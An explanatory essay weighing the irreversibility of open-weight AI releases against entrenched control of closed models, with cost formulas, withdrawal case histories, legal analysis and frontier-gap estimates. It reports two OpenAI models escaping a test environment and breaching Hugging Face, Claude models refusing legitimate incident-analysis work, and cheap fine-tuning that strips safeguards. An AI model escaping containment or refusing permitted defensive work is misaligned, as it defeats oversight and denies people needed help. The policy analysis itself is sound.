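# Open release and entrenched control of AI: which mistake is harder to undo

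## The two mistakes and a common scale for comparing them

The AI model behind a modern chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model produces useful output, and the final weights contain what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model and change it. Some developers publish the file, which is called open-weight release. Others keep it on their own servers and let customers use the model remotely.

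People have disputed for years whether it is safer to release AI models openly or restrict access to them, and each side warns of an irreversible mistake. Critics of release point out that a published model stays published, even if it turns out to help people make weapons or break into computer systems. Critics of restriction answer that if only a few companies or governments hold the most capable models, they may gain power over everyone else that nobody can later remove. Comparing these warnings requires definitions and a scale that covers both harms that last two years and harms that last forever.

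### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, lists seven grades of access to a model. In the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. In the second, people can use it only through a single application, such as the image generator Midjourney. The third offers access through an API, an interface that lets other people's programs send requests to the model. The fourth adds fine-tuning through the API, so customers can train the model further on their own examples, though the weights never leave the company. Open release begins with the fifth grade, in which the weights can be downloaded, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The last two grades add the training data and code, with or without limits on use.

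The term "open source" properly applies to the far end of that list. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that many models labelled "open" come without their training data or full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild them from scratch. This matters less for safety and power than it might seem, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result without paying for its development.

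While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer handles every request and can monitor for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, and close accounts. It can also fix a flaw for all users at once or switch the model off. Releasing the weights reduces each of these powers to a different degree.

A developer that releases a model openly loses almost all ability to monitor its use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, observe that by default the developer cannot see how people use an open model, whether they run it at home or on rented machines. Companies that specialise in hosting open models are an exception, because they know which models they run and could cooperate with the developer. The developer can still publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. To withdraw the model, the developer can stop its own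 downloads and ask hosting sites to delete their copies, but the copies already on other people's disks remain.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove a model's trained refusals. A licence can forbid this or any other use, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use. Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

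Closed access slows proliferation, the spread of a capability to many actors, but does not rule it out. Gomes also describes how Qi and colleagues (2024) undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. A closed provider can still respond by tightening the service or shutting it down. Thieves might also take the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

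Every power the developer loses makes the user more independent. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. A laboratory can repeat an experiment next year on exactly the same model. An opposition newspaper can use a model without a company, or a government pressuring that company, being able to read its requests or cut off its access. Much of the case for release rests on this last kind of independence.

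### How restriction could lead to entrenched control

Entrenched control is control over AI, or over a state or market through AI, that the people subject to it can no longer remove by ordinary means such as elections, courts, strikes, competition or dismissal by a board. Entrenched control is a lock-in if it would last indefinitely because nothing inside or outside the arrangement could change it.

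The holder could be a government that uses AI to watch its population and identify the disloyal. It could be a company whose models so many others depend on that neither customers nor regulators can risk confronting it. Or it could be a small group within either, such as a few executives or officers who control the most capable systems and no longer need the consent of the rest of the institution.

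Restricting models could contribute to entrenched control in several steps, of which the economic ones are the best documented. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cumulative advantage in which access to computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers and developers, and their money pays for more computing power. Researchers without such resources can no longer compete, and they also lose the ability to check what the leading companies claim about their systems. Hrant Kostanyan writes in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three providers account for roughly 88% of American enterprises' API use of AI in production. Kostanyan works for the AI company Reflection and argues for open weights, so he has an interest in the figure, but nobody seriously disputes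 that the market is concentrated.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, takes up the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a firm that dominates its market can afford political influence and has good reason to want it, and can then use that influence to protect its market. The same dependence exists between countries on a larger scale. According to figures Gomes collects, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in AI computing clusters and China about 15%, and only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the specialised chips that AI needs. A government elsewhere that cannot download a capable model has to rent one from abroad and send its citizens' data along with the request.

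Open weights interrupt this sequence by giving outsiders a model they own. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and will not do for every user, whereas people with the weights can make different choices. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, goes much further and presents open weights as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarian rule. Gomes worries that where people cannot get a model legitimately, some will use it covertly or turn to foreign providers that no one can audit, so the restriction will provide less safety than it appears to.

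This argument has two weaknesses. First, publishing weights does not redistribute chips or power stations, and *Artificial Intelligence* finds that concentration increases further up the supply chain. A world with excellent free models would still be concentrated if two or three owners held the machines needed to run them at scale. Second, the argument infers permanence from concentration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why the available means of correction would fail. An 88% market share is evidence about who is ahead, but reveals very little about how hard they would be to dislodge.

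### The choice, and what counts as a mistake

The basic decision is whether to release a capable model or keep it with a few holders. Intermediate arrangements may well be better than either, but comparing the two basic options makes the stakes clearer. In September, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that American policymakers had given surprisingly little attention to what their government should do about open-weight models, when most of the capable ones were Chinese.

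Release is a mistake if the published model leads to harm that withholding it would have prevented, and if that harm outweighs the good. Restriction is a mistake if it does more harm than good by helping to entrench a few holders whom release would have kept in check. Both definitions compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. For release, Kapoor and colleagues call this comparison marginal risk, meaning the misuse an open model adds beyond what closed models or older tools such as web search already allow. They reviewed seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to biological weapons, and found that past studies mostly failed to measure marginal risk. Their survey dates from early 2024 and concerns models much weaker than today's, so it is better evidence about the quality of the studies than about the current danger.

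How much a release adds depends on its substitutes, the other models or methods that would give an actor the same capability. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, a delay known as the frontier gap. If a comparable open model will appear within half a year whatever one developer does, then withholding prevents roughly half a year of harm. The same reasoning applies to the other mistake, though advocates of openness seldom apply it. One developer's refusal to publish adds little to anyone's entrenchment if rivals can soon download something similar.

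This reasoning can overlook risks that accumulate. Bengio and colleagues warn that each release in a series can add a small, acceptable risk while the series as a whole adds a large one. A series of restrictions could build up entrenched control in the same way.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Even researchers who study irreversibility use the word "irreversible" loosely. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) identified 91 scientific articles that relied on the idea, and about three-quarters of them gave no explicit definition. Some articles used the term categorically, as with the extinction of a species. Others used it relative to a period that matters to people, and those periods differed enormously. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguished a "political" horizon of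 less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A dictatorship that lasts eighty years is irreversible for practically everyone who lives under it, but temporary on the ethical horizon.

Economists first studied irreversibility in decisions about natural landscapes. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) start with decisions that would be infinitely costly to reverse, then widen the idea to include less extreme cases. The economist Claude Henry, also in 1974, defined a decision as irreversible if it greatly reduces, for a long time, the variety of choices that remain possible.

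Applied to AI, these definitions can rank the two mistakes differently. Publishing weights meets the infinite-cost test immediately, because no amount of money can recover every copy. A dictatorship that a revolution could topple, even with terrible losses, does not meet it. Henry's definition may well reverse the order. One more open model, in a world that already has several like it, leaves society with nearly all the choices it had before, while a ruler who controls the courts and the press removes a great many of them, even if the regime falls after forty years. Some of the disagreement about which mistake is "the irreversible one" seems to be about which test to use.

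*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with full irreversibility as the end point. The degree depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether something else can substitute for what people lost. Verbruggen defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore how well a system functions, so it need not mean putting every object back where it was.

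Recall means taking back the thing itself, whether that is every copy of a model or a grant of power. Recovery means ending the harm, whether or not anyone can recall what caused it. If a published model is good at exploiting a certain kind of software flaw, and programmers then repair that flaw everywhere, society has recovered even though every copy is still in circulation. With a grant of power, recall can remain legally possible while the harm continues. A parliament may keep the right to revoke an emergency decree by a single vote, but no longer dare to hold that vote. A published model cannot be recalled, so the decision to release one depends mostly on the chance of recovery.

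A second distinction is between how long a cause lasts and how long its damage lasts. A model may be obsolete and unused within two years, but the deaths it helped to cause are permanent. Likewise, a regime may collapse without undoing the deaths it caused or restoring the institutions it hollowed out. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes such losses as irreparable, meaning that nothing can restore the earlier state or that whatever can be done is not enough. Both mistakes can cause irreparable damage in a short time, and any difference between them is in how long they go on causing it.

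### Putting both mistakes on one scale

Suppose a mistake does harm worth L a year for as long as it continues. The unit can be money, lives or anything else, provided it is the same for both mistakes. Suppose also that the harm ends at a constant recovery rate of h a year. The chance that it is still going on after t years is then e^(−ht), and it lasts 1/h years on average, so a rate of 0.5 means two years. Finally, suppose that later losses count for less than present ones, at a discount rate of r a year, which gives a loss t years away the weight e^(−rt). Multiplying the yearly harm by the chance and the weight, and adding up over all future time, gives

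cost = L / (r + h).

A harm that never ends has h = 0 and costs L/r. In practice nobody knows beforehand whether a mistake is of the permanent kind. If it is permanent with probability p, and otherwise ends at rate h, the expected cost is

cost = L × [ p/r + (1 − p)/(r + h) ].

With L = 1 and a discount rate of 2%, a two-year harm has a total discounted loss of about 1.9, a fifty-year harm 25 and a permanent one 50. If a harm has a 10% chance of being permanent and otherwise lasts two years, the expected loss is about 6.7, and 5 of that comes from the chance of permanence. A 4% chance is enough to double the loss from a two-year harm. The table repeats the calculation for two other discount rates.

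| Harm of 1 a year | r = 1% | r = 2% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts two years on average | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Same, with a 10% chance that it never ends | 11.8 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Lasts fifty years on average | 33 | 25 | 14 |
| Never ends | 100 | 50 | 20 |

All these inputs are illustrative, including the recovery rates of 0.5 for released models and 0.02 for entrenched rulers, which nobody has measured. The calculation shows how much the comparison depends on them. At a 2% discount rate, a release that is certain to cause two years of harm is about as bad as a restriction with a 4% chance of causing permanent harm of the same yearly size. Someone who thinks the release is the worse mistake must therefore believe that its yearly harm is much larger, that its harm may also be permanent, or that the chance of entrenchment is below a few per cent. Each belief is reasonable, and each needs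 different evidence.

L, the harm for a given year, has to include all the future losses that follow from that year's damage. A short-lived cause can therefore do more total harm than a permanent one if its damage can't be repaired. If each year of a model's misuse creates a new loss of 1 a year that never ends, then at a 2% discount rate L is 50 instead of 1. Misuse that stops after two years on average then does a total harm of about 96, nearly twice the 50 from a permanent harm of 1 a year.

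The constant recovery rate is a simplification, because some harms become easier to end as defences improve and some rulers become harder to remove the longer they stay. The mixed formula captures part of this, because the longer a harm has lasted, the more likely it is to be permanent. With the 10% chance of permanence and an expected duration of two years otherwise, a harm that is still going on after five years has about a 58% chance of being permanent.

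The discount rate is more contentious. Few people object to discounting for uncertainty. If there is some chance each year that the whole issue will become moot, later losses are less likely to occur and should count for less. On this reading, a 2% rate means the issue will matter for fifty years on average, which is why a permanent harm comes to exactly 50. But many philosophers and a fair number of economists reject discounting the losses of future people merely because those people live later. Without any discounting, the total loss from a permanent harm has no upper limit, and even a tiny p outweighs every temporary harm. In the table, lowering the rate from 5% to 1% barely changes the two-year row but multiplies the bottom row by five, so a low rate favours whichever side can plausibly argue that the harm it fears is permanent.

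### The chance of catastrophe during exposure

Yearly harm leaves out one danger, that something irreparable happens while the mistake lasts. A published model might help someone to start a pandemic before defences catch up, and an entrenched government with no one to restrain it might start a war. Say that such a catastrophe occurs at a rate of c a year during the exposure, and that the exposure ends at the recovery rate h. Whichever comes first settles the matter, and the total probability of catastrophe is

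c / (c + h).

With c at 1% a year, the probability of catastrophe is about 2% if the exposure lasts two years on average (h = 0.5) and 33% if it lasts fifty (h = 0.02). To reach 33% in the two-year case, c would have to be 25% a year. If there is no recovery at all, catastrophe is eventually certain however small c is, provided c does not decline. These numbers are again illustrative, and c is probably the hardest quantity to estimate because such a catastrophe has never happened.

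The formula contains no discount rate, so people who disagree about future generations can both use it. People who doubt that all losses can be measured in one unit can still use part of it. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2010) distinguishes two meanings of the word. One is a loss of flexibility, which can be measured as option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves other choices open while people learn more. The other is the loss of something unique that no amount of anything else can make up for. People who think of political freedom or a million lives in the second way will find any figure for L arbitrary, but they can compare how likely each mistake is to cause that loss using only c and h.

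## Checking whether released weights can be withdrawn

In June 2026 the US government made an American developer switch off one of the most capable closed models. Four days later a Chinese company published the strongest open-weight model then available. These two events are the best recent evidence on how withdrawal works for closed and open-weight models.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and the release of GLM-5.2

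Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 as a guarded counterpart to Mythos 5, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both models. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone.

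Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of bypassing a model's safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* traces it to researchers reportedly working at Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same without a jailbreak. If that is right, the suspension prevented very little misuse, but Anthropic was not neutral and the government gave no details in its letter.

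Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Next Web reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, with reduced usage limits for the first week.

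Sources disagree about when the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the open release on 13 June, the day after the order, but on that day Z.ai gave access only to paying subscribers. The programmer Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, dates the weights to 16 June, and both Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* and NVIDIA's page for the model give the same date. Graylin and Rosenwasser also see the release as a reply to Washington. Z.ai's documentation, as quoted by SemiAnalysis, did advertise the model as having "no regional limits". But a model of this size takes longer than a few days to train, so the order can have affected at most the timing and the slogan.

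If officials had discovered a catastrophic flaw in Fable 5, they could have ended public access the same evening and restored it once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Nobody could have ended access to GLM-5.2 on 17 June, because downloaded copies would have kept working even if Z.ai had deleted its page and closed its service.

The episode also shows how easily a government can cut off access to a closed model. One letter cut off a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the letter may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends a question to a hosted model never receives its weights, and that Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries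 and applied it to all foreigners. A customer sued on 23 June. Neither the legal objections nor the lawsuit helped users in the meantime, because Anthropic complied at once. In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 after the administration merely asked it to.

So in practice, anyone who can put enough pressure on the company that runs a closed model can get it withdrawn. Restoring access also did not undo all the damage. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect foreign customers' trust to be hard to rebuild. Switching a model off also does not stop distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on answers it has already collected.

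### How copies of a published model spread

GLM-5.2 consists of 753 billion numbers and fills 1.51 terabytes, too much for an ordinary computer to run, but it still spread quickly. A day after publication, Willison could choose among nine providers that offered it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' servers. NVIDIA added it to its own service on 2 July.

Later that month, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate. According to Brookings, those models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face said, in an account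 quoted by Lawfare, that the model did in hours what would usually take days. The staff used a version that NVIDIA had "quantized", storing the numbers at lower precision so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Z.ai, the model's developer, had no part in this and could not have prevented it. This use was beneficial, but a developer has no more control over a criminal's private copy.

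Quantizing is one of many changes people make. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists others: they can train a model for a new purpose, combine it with other models, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an agent that operates software, and pass on the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of text models that people have trained specifically to disable their safeguards. Each modified version is a different file, so a search for exact copies of the original will miss it.

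To trace these descendants, researchers can infer which base model a variant comes from, or hide a watermark in the weights that survives some modification. A determined person can defeat both methods, though *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that they still make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards. A watermark can help police identify a copy only after they have found it.

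### Attempts to take models back

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. A torrent spreads a file among its downloaders' computers, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to hosting sites, and some copies disappeared. But within weeks programmers had made the models run on laptops, and researchers at Stanford had built a chatbot from the smallest one. Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, openly that July.

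The company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power, asked Hugging Face to take it down but dropped the request almost immediately. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found child sexual abuse images in the public dataset used to train the model and urged hosts to stop distributing versions without safety measures. Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until their users pointed them to one of the many other copies.

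In April 2024, a team at Microsoft posted the language model WizardLM-2, then removed it about a day later after realising that they had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had downloaded it posted it again, as its licence allowed.

Those cases are old, and the models are weak by current standards, but the pattern continued in 2025. In late August, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a system that can generate speech in an imitated voice. In early September, Microsoft disabled the project's code page because people were using the system in ways it had not intended. Volunteers kept the code and the largest model available elsewhere. A few months earlier, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai had banned models that imitate real people, and users moved thousands of those models to Hugging Face.

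In each of these cases, the withdrawal caused users some inconvenience. The cases are good evidence that voluntary deletion fails for popular models. They don't prove that every withdrawal must fail, because nobody hears about an obscure model that vanished when its only page went down. They are also much weaker evidence about what a serious ban could do, because they involved companies removing models from their own websites or sending notices, without police, criminal penalties or cooperation between governments.

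### Whom each remaining lever reaches

Hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model's page in minutes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Deletion doesn't stop anyone who already has the file or knows where to find a torrent. Hosts could also require identification before a download, which would discourage some malicious users, but a single verified user could defeat this by reposting the weights.

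A licence can restrain companies with lawyers, but many licences do not try to restrict use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences, and traditional open-source licences of this kind cannot forbid particular applications. When developers do impose limits, as Meta did on military use, those limits may have no legal basis. Copyright requires a human author, and according to the paper it is doubtful that weights qualify, though no court has settled the matter. The same doubt affects the takedown notices developers send to hosts, which usually rest on copyright.

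Liability works similarly, but with more money at stake. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, developers are liable for defective AI systems without proof of fault, and Gomes notes that companies deploying modified models are also liable. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it doesn't apply to many of the volunteers who repost models. The United States has no federal liability statute for AI, so claims there depend on state law and on how courts interpret existing rules. The risk of lawsuits will lead a bank to stop using a withdrawn model, but it won't stop an anonymous extortionist.

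For the largest models, restricting use through cloud providers may be the most effective option left. Few people own machines that can run GLM-5.2 at a useful speed, so most have to rent them or buy access from someone who owns them, and a government can order companies under its jurisdiction not to host the model. Such an order would not stop people who have their own servers, rent abroad, or rent a bare machine without disclosing what they run on it. It would also become less effective as people adapt the model, because quantized versions and smaller descendants need less hardware.

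Export controls are strong before a model's weights are published and almost useless afterwards. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving unpublished weights to a foreigner is probably an export, and much more clearly so than answering a foreigner's questions. But the American rules exempt software that has been widely disseminated. A Biden administration rule would have put the weights of the most advanced models on the control list, but it also exempted published weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. American export rules also cannot stop a developer in Beijing from publishing its own work.

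Limits on chips constrain large-scale users and anyone who wants to train the next model, but they cannot affect copies of a model or chips that people already have. Even their effect on training is disputed. GLM-5.2 was trained entirely on hardware from China's Huawei. Tom's Hardware takes this as proof that China can produce such a model without American chips, though not that its chips have caught up with NVIDIA's. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of chip controls may even have hastened China's progress by forcing it to become self-sufficient. That is possible, but nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited NVIDIA chips. Chip limits do restrict how many copies of a model people can run at once, which helps a great deal against a million automated attackers but very little against one person who needs a few weeks of advice.

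### Whether a ban on open-weight models could be enforced

American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026, but the United States had enacted no blanket ban by 28 July, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Open Source For You that a ban was "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available on the internet.

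MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, disagrees in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He opposes a general ban but wants governments to be able to outlaw models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law applies to all of these companies. He expects an outlawed model to survive only underground, alongside stolen credit cards and illicit weapons. He accepts that facilities and users abroad are a gap and proposes to close it through cooperation with China.

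Chan and MacCarthy disagree less than it appears. Chan is right that no law will remove every copy, and MacCarthy is right that a law could keep a model out of ordinary businesses. Judging whether a law would also stop the users who matter requires the right comparison, and MacCarthy mentions three: guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material. Guns are a poor comparison because nobody can duplicate one for free. Copyright is closer, and pirated films are still easy to find after decades of enforcement. Abuse material also circulates, but under much greater pressure, because possession is a serious crime in most countries and their police forces cooperate. A ban on a dangerous model would need a similar level of international agreement, and many of the best open models now come from China.

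The ban would also be awkward to draft. The Atlantic Council asks how it would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A ban on all descendants would cover much domestic software, while anyone could evade a ban on only the original file by training the model for another hour.

The legal tools may not be adequate either. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes proposals to use emergency economic powers, and suggests that a company alleging theft of its intellectual property should instead ask the US International Trade Commission to exclude the product. The emergency powers do not extend to "informational materials", which might well include published weights. In 2015 a federal appeals court held, in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission*, that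 the commission's authority covers physical articles but not electronic transmissions, the way weights are distributed.

The constitutional protection of speech may also apply, though it remains unclear whether weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech safeguards into any licensing scheme even so. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that equal protection poses minimal obstacles, but that the government would have to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models.

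Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of a model, but only at the right chokepoints. The scholarship of 2026 supports a ban as a way to keep a model out of lawful use, but gives little reason to expect that a ban would stop a capable criminal group or a foreign state. A government could do far more by acting before publication, when few copies exist and it knows who has them.

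### Nuclear weapons, encryption and scarce materials

Some dangerous technologies have been easier to take back than software. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, using highly enriched uranium from its own plant. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after he took office in 1989. Engineers dismantled the bombs and melted down the uranium. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs in 1993. International inspectors could then compare the plant's production records with the remaining uranium.

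Even this reversal was partial, because the engineers still knew how to build a bomb and South Africa kept the uranium, under inspection. The result was durable because knowledge alone could not produce another weapon. A country also needs tens of kilograms of a material that takes a large industrial plant to make and that inspectors can weigh. It also helped that a single government held all the bombs and wanted to get rid of them.

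Strong encryption had no such bottleneck, because anyone with a computer could use it once they had the code. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their messages, and it soon spread abroad. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition at the time, and prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case without charges in 1996. Supporters printed the source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a working program. The government relaxed most of its controls in 2000.

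Published weights resemble encryption software in how they are copied and, to some extent, nuclear weapons in what it takes to build them. The requirements for running them fall between the two and vary by model. A model that runs on a laptop is as hard to withdraw as PGP was. If a model needs a rack of specialised processors, governments can try to control those because they are scarce, but they are much harder to control than enriched uranium. Companies have sold millions of them for ordinary commercial use, and an inspector who finds a data centre full of them cannot tell from the hardware which model is running. Withdrawing a published model could also require thousands of holders to give up their copies, whereas South Africa's disarmament needed the consent of one government.

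## Estimating how long a released model stays dangerous

Nobody can take back a published model, so the harm from a bad release ends only when the model is no longer useful to people who would misuse it. Supporters of open release often expect that to happen soon, because better models will replace it, attackers would have had something as good within months anyway, and defenders will repair the weaknesses it can exploit. Similarly, many copies of a computer virus from 2005 still exist, but they can do very little to an up-to-date computer.

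This argument conflates two ways for harm to end. Once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, the release no longer adds to the danger, but the danger continues, and only defence reduces it. For example, if criminals move from one open model to a stronger one, the old model is obsolete but their victims are no safer.

### How soon attackers would have had a substitute

The frontier gap gives a rough estimate of the wait when the developer deciding whether to publish has the leading closed model.

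In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the most detailed estimate for hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its staff gave GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The staff also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer such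 networks than short tasks. A stalled attack also doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model independently. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber skills resembled those of a closed model from four months earlier (February 2026), and its overall abilities those of one from six months earlier (December 2025).

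The research group Epoch AI combines many cyber tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 160 on it in October. That put it between a closed model from March (157) and two from April (162 and 165). They conclude that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months, but warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

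The most recent figures for general capability come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It counts the days from the release of an open model's weights back to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on an index of many benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open model.

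| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, at release | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber, at release | about 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General, at release | about 6 months |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Cyber, counted back from October | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General, at release | 64 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General, counted back from 3 December | 93 days |

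Some of the disagreement is about which date to count from. GLM-5.3's weights had been public since August, so at release it trailed the April models by four to five months, which is within AISI's range. For a release decision, the gap at release is the better number because it measures how long attackers had to wait.

The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open models somewhat. The analysis uses older models, but the same problem could affect any newer estimate that relies on public tests.

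None of these figures suits a developer whose model is behind the frontier, because releasing that model adds only the capabilities attackers cannot already download. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, was the best American open-weight model but scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been public for almost a month. On that index, at least, Ergo gave attackers no new capability.

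### How a gap becomes preparation time

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this kind of delay an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that the cost of matching any given capability keeps falling, so stopping its spread for good would require increasingly intrusive controls. But society can use the time between when a leading developer shows that a capability exists and when almost anyone can have it to prepare.

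*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why there is such a delay. As chips and training methods improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect). The developers with the most computing power also get further with the same budget (the performance effect). They therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first and can warn others, or use their better models to build defences, before it spreads. Eventually it reaches private homes. According to a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

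The value of a buffer depends on how long defence takes. Suppose that defenders need D months to prepare, starting when the first closed model has the capability, and that an open model follows after G months. Attackers then have an open model and unprepared targets for D − G months, or for no time if G is larger. If defence takes a year, a fall in the gap from 8 months to 5.5, the midpoints of AISI's two ranges, lengthens the exposure from 4 months to 6.5, or by more than 60%. If defence takes five years, the same fall lengthens it from 52 months to 54.5, or by only about 5%. If the leading developer publishes its weights on the first day, G is zero and the exposure lasts for the whole of D. The one-year and five-year figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a delay of a few months is most valuable against threats that defenders can deal with in about that time.

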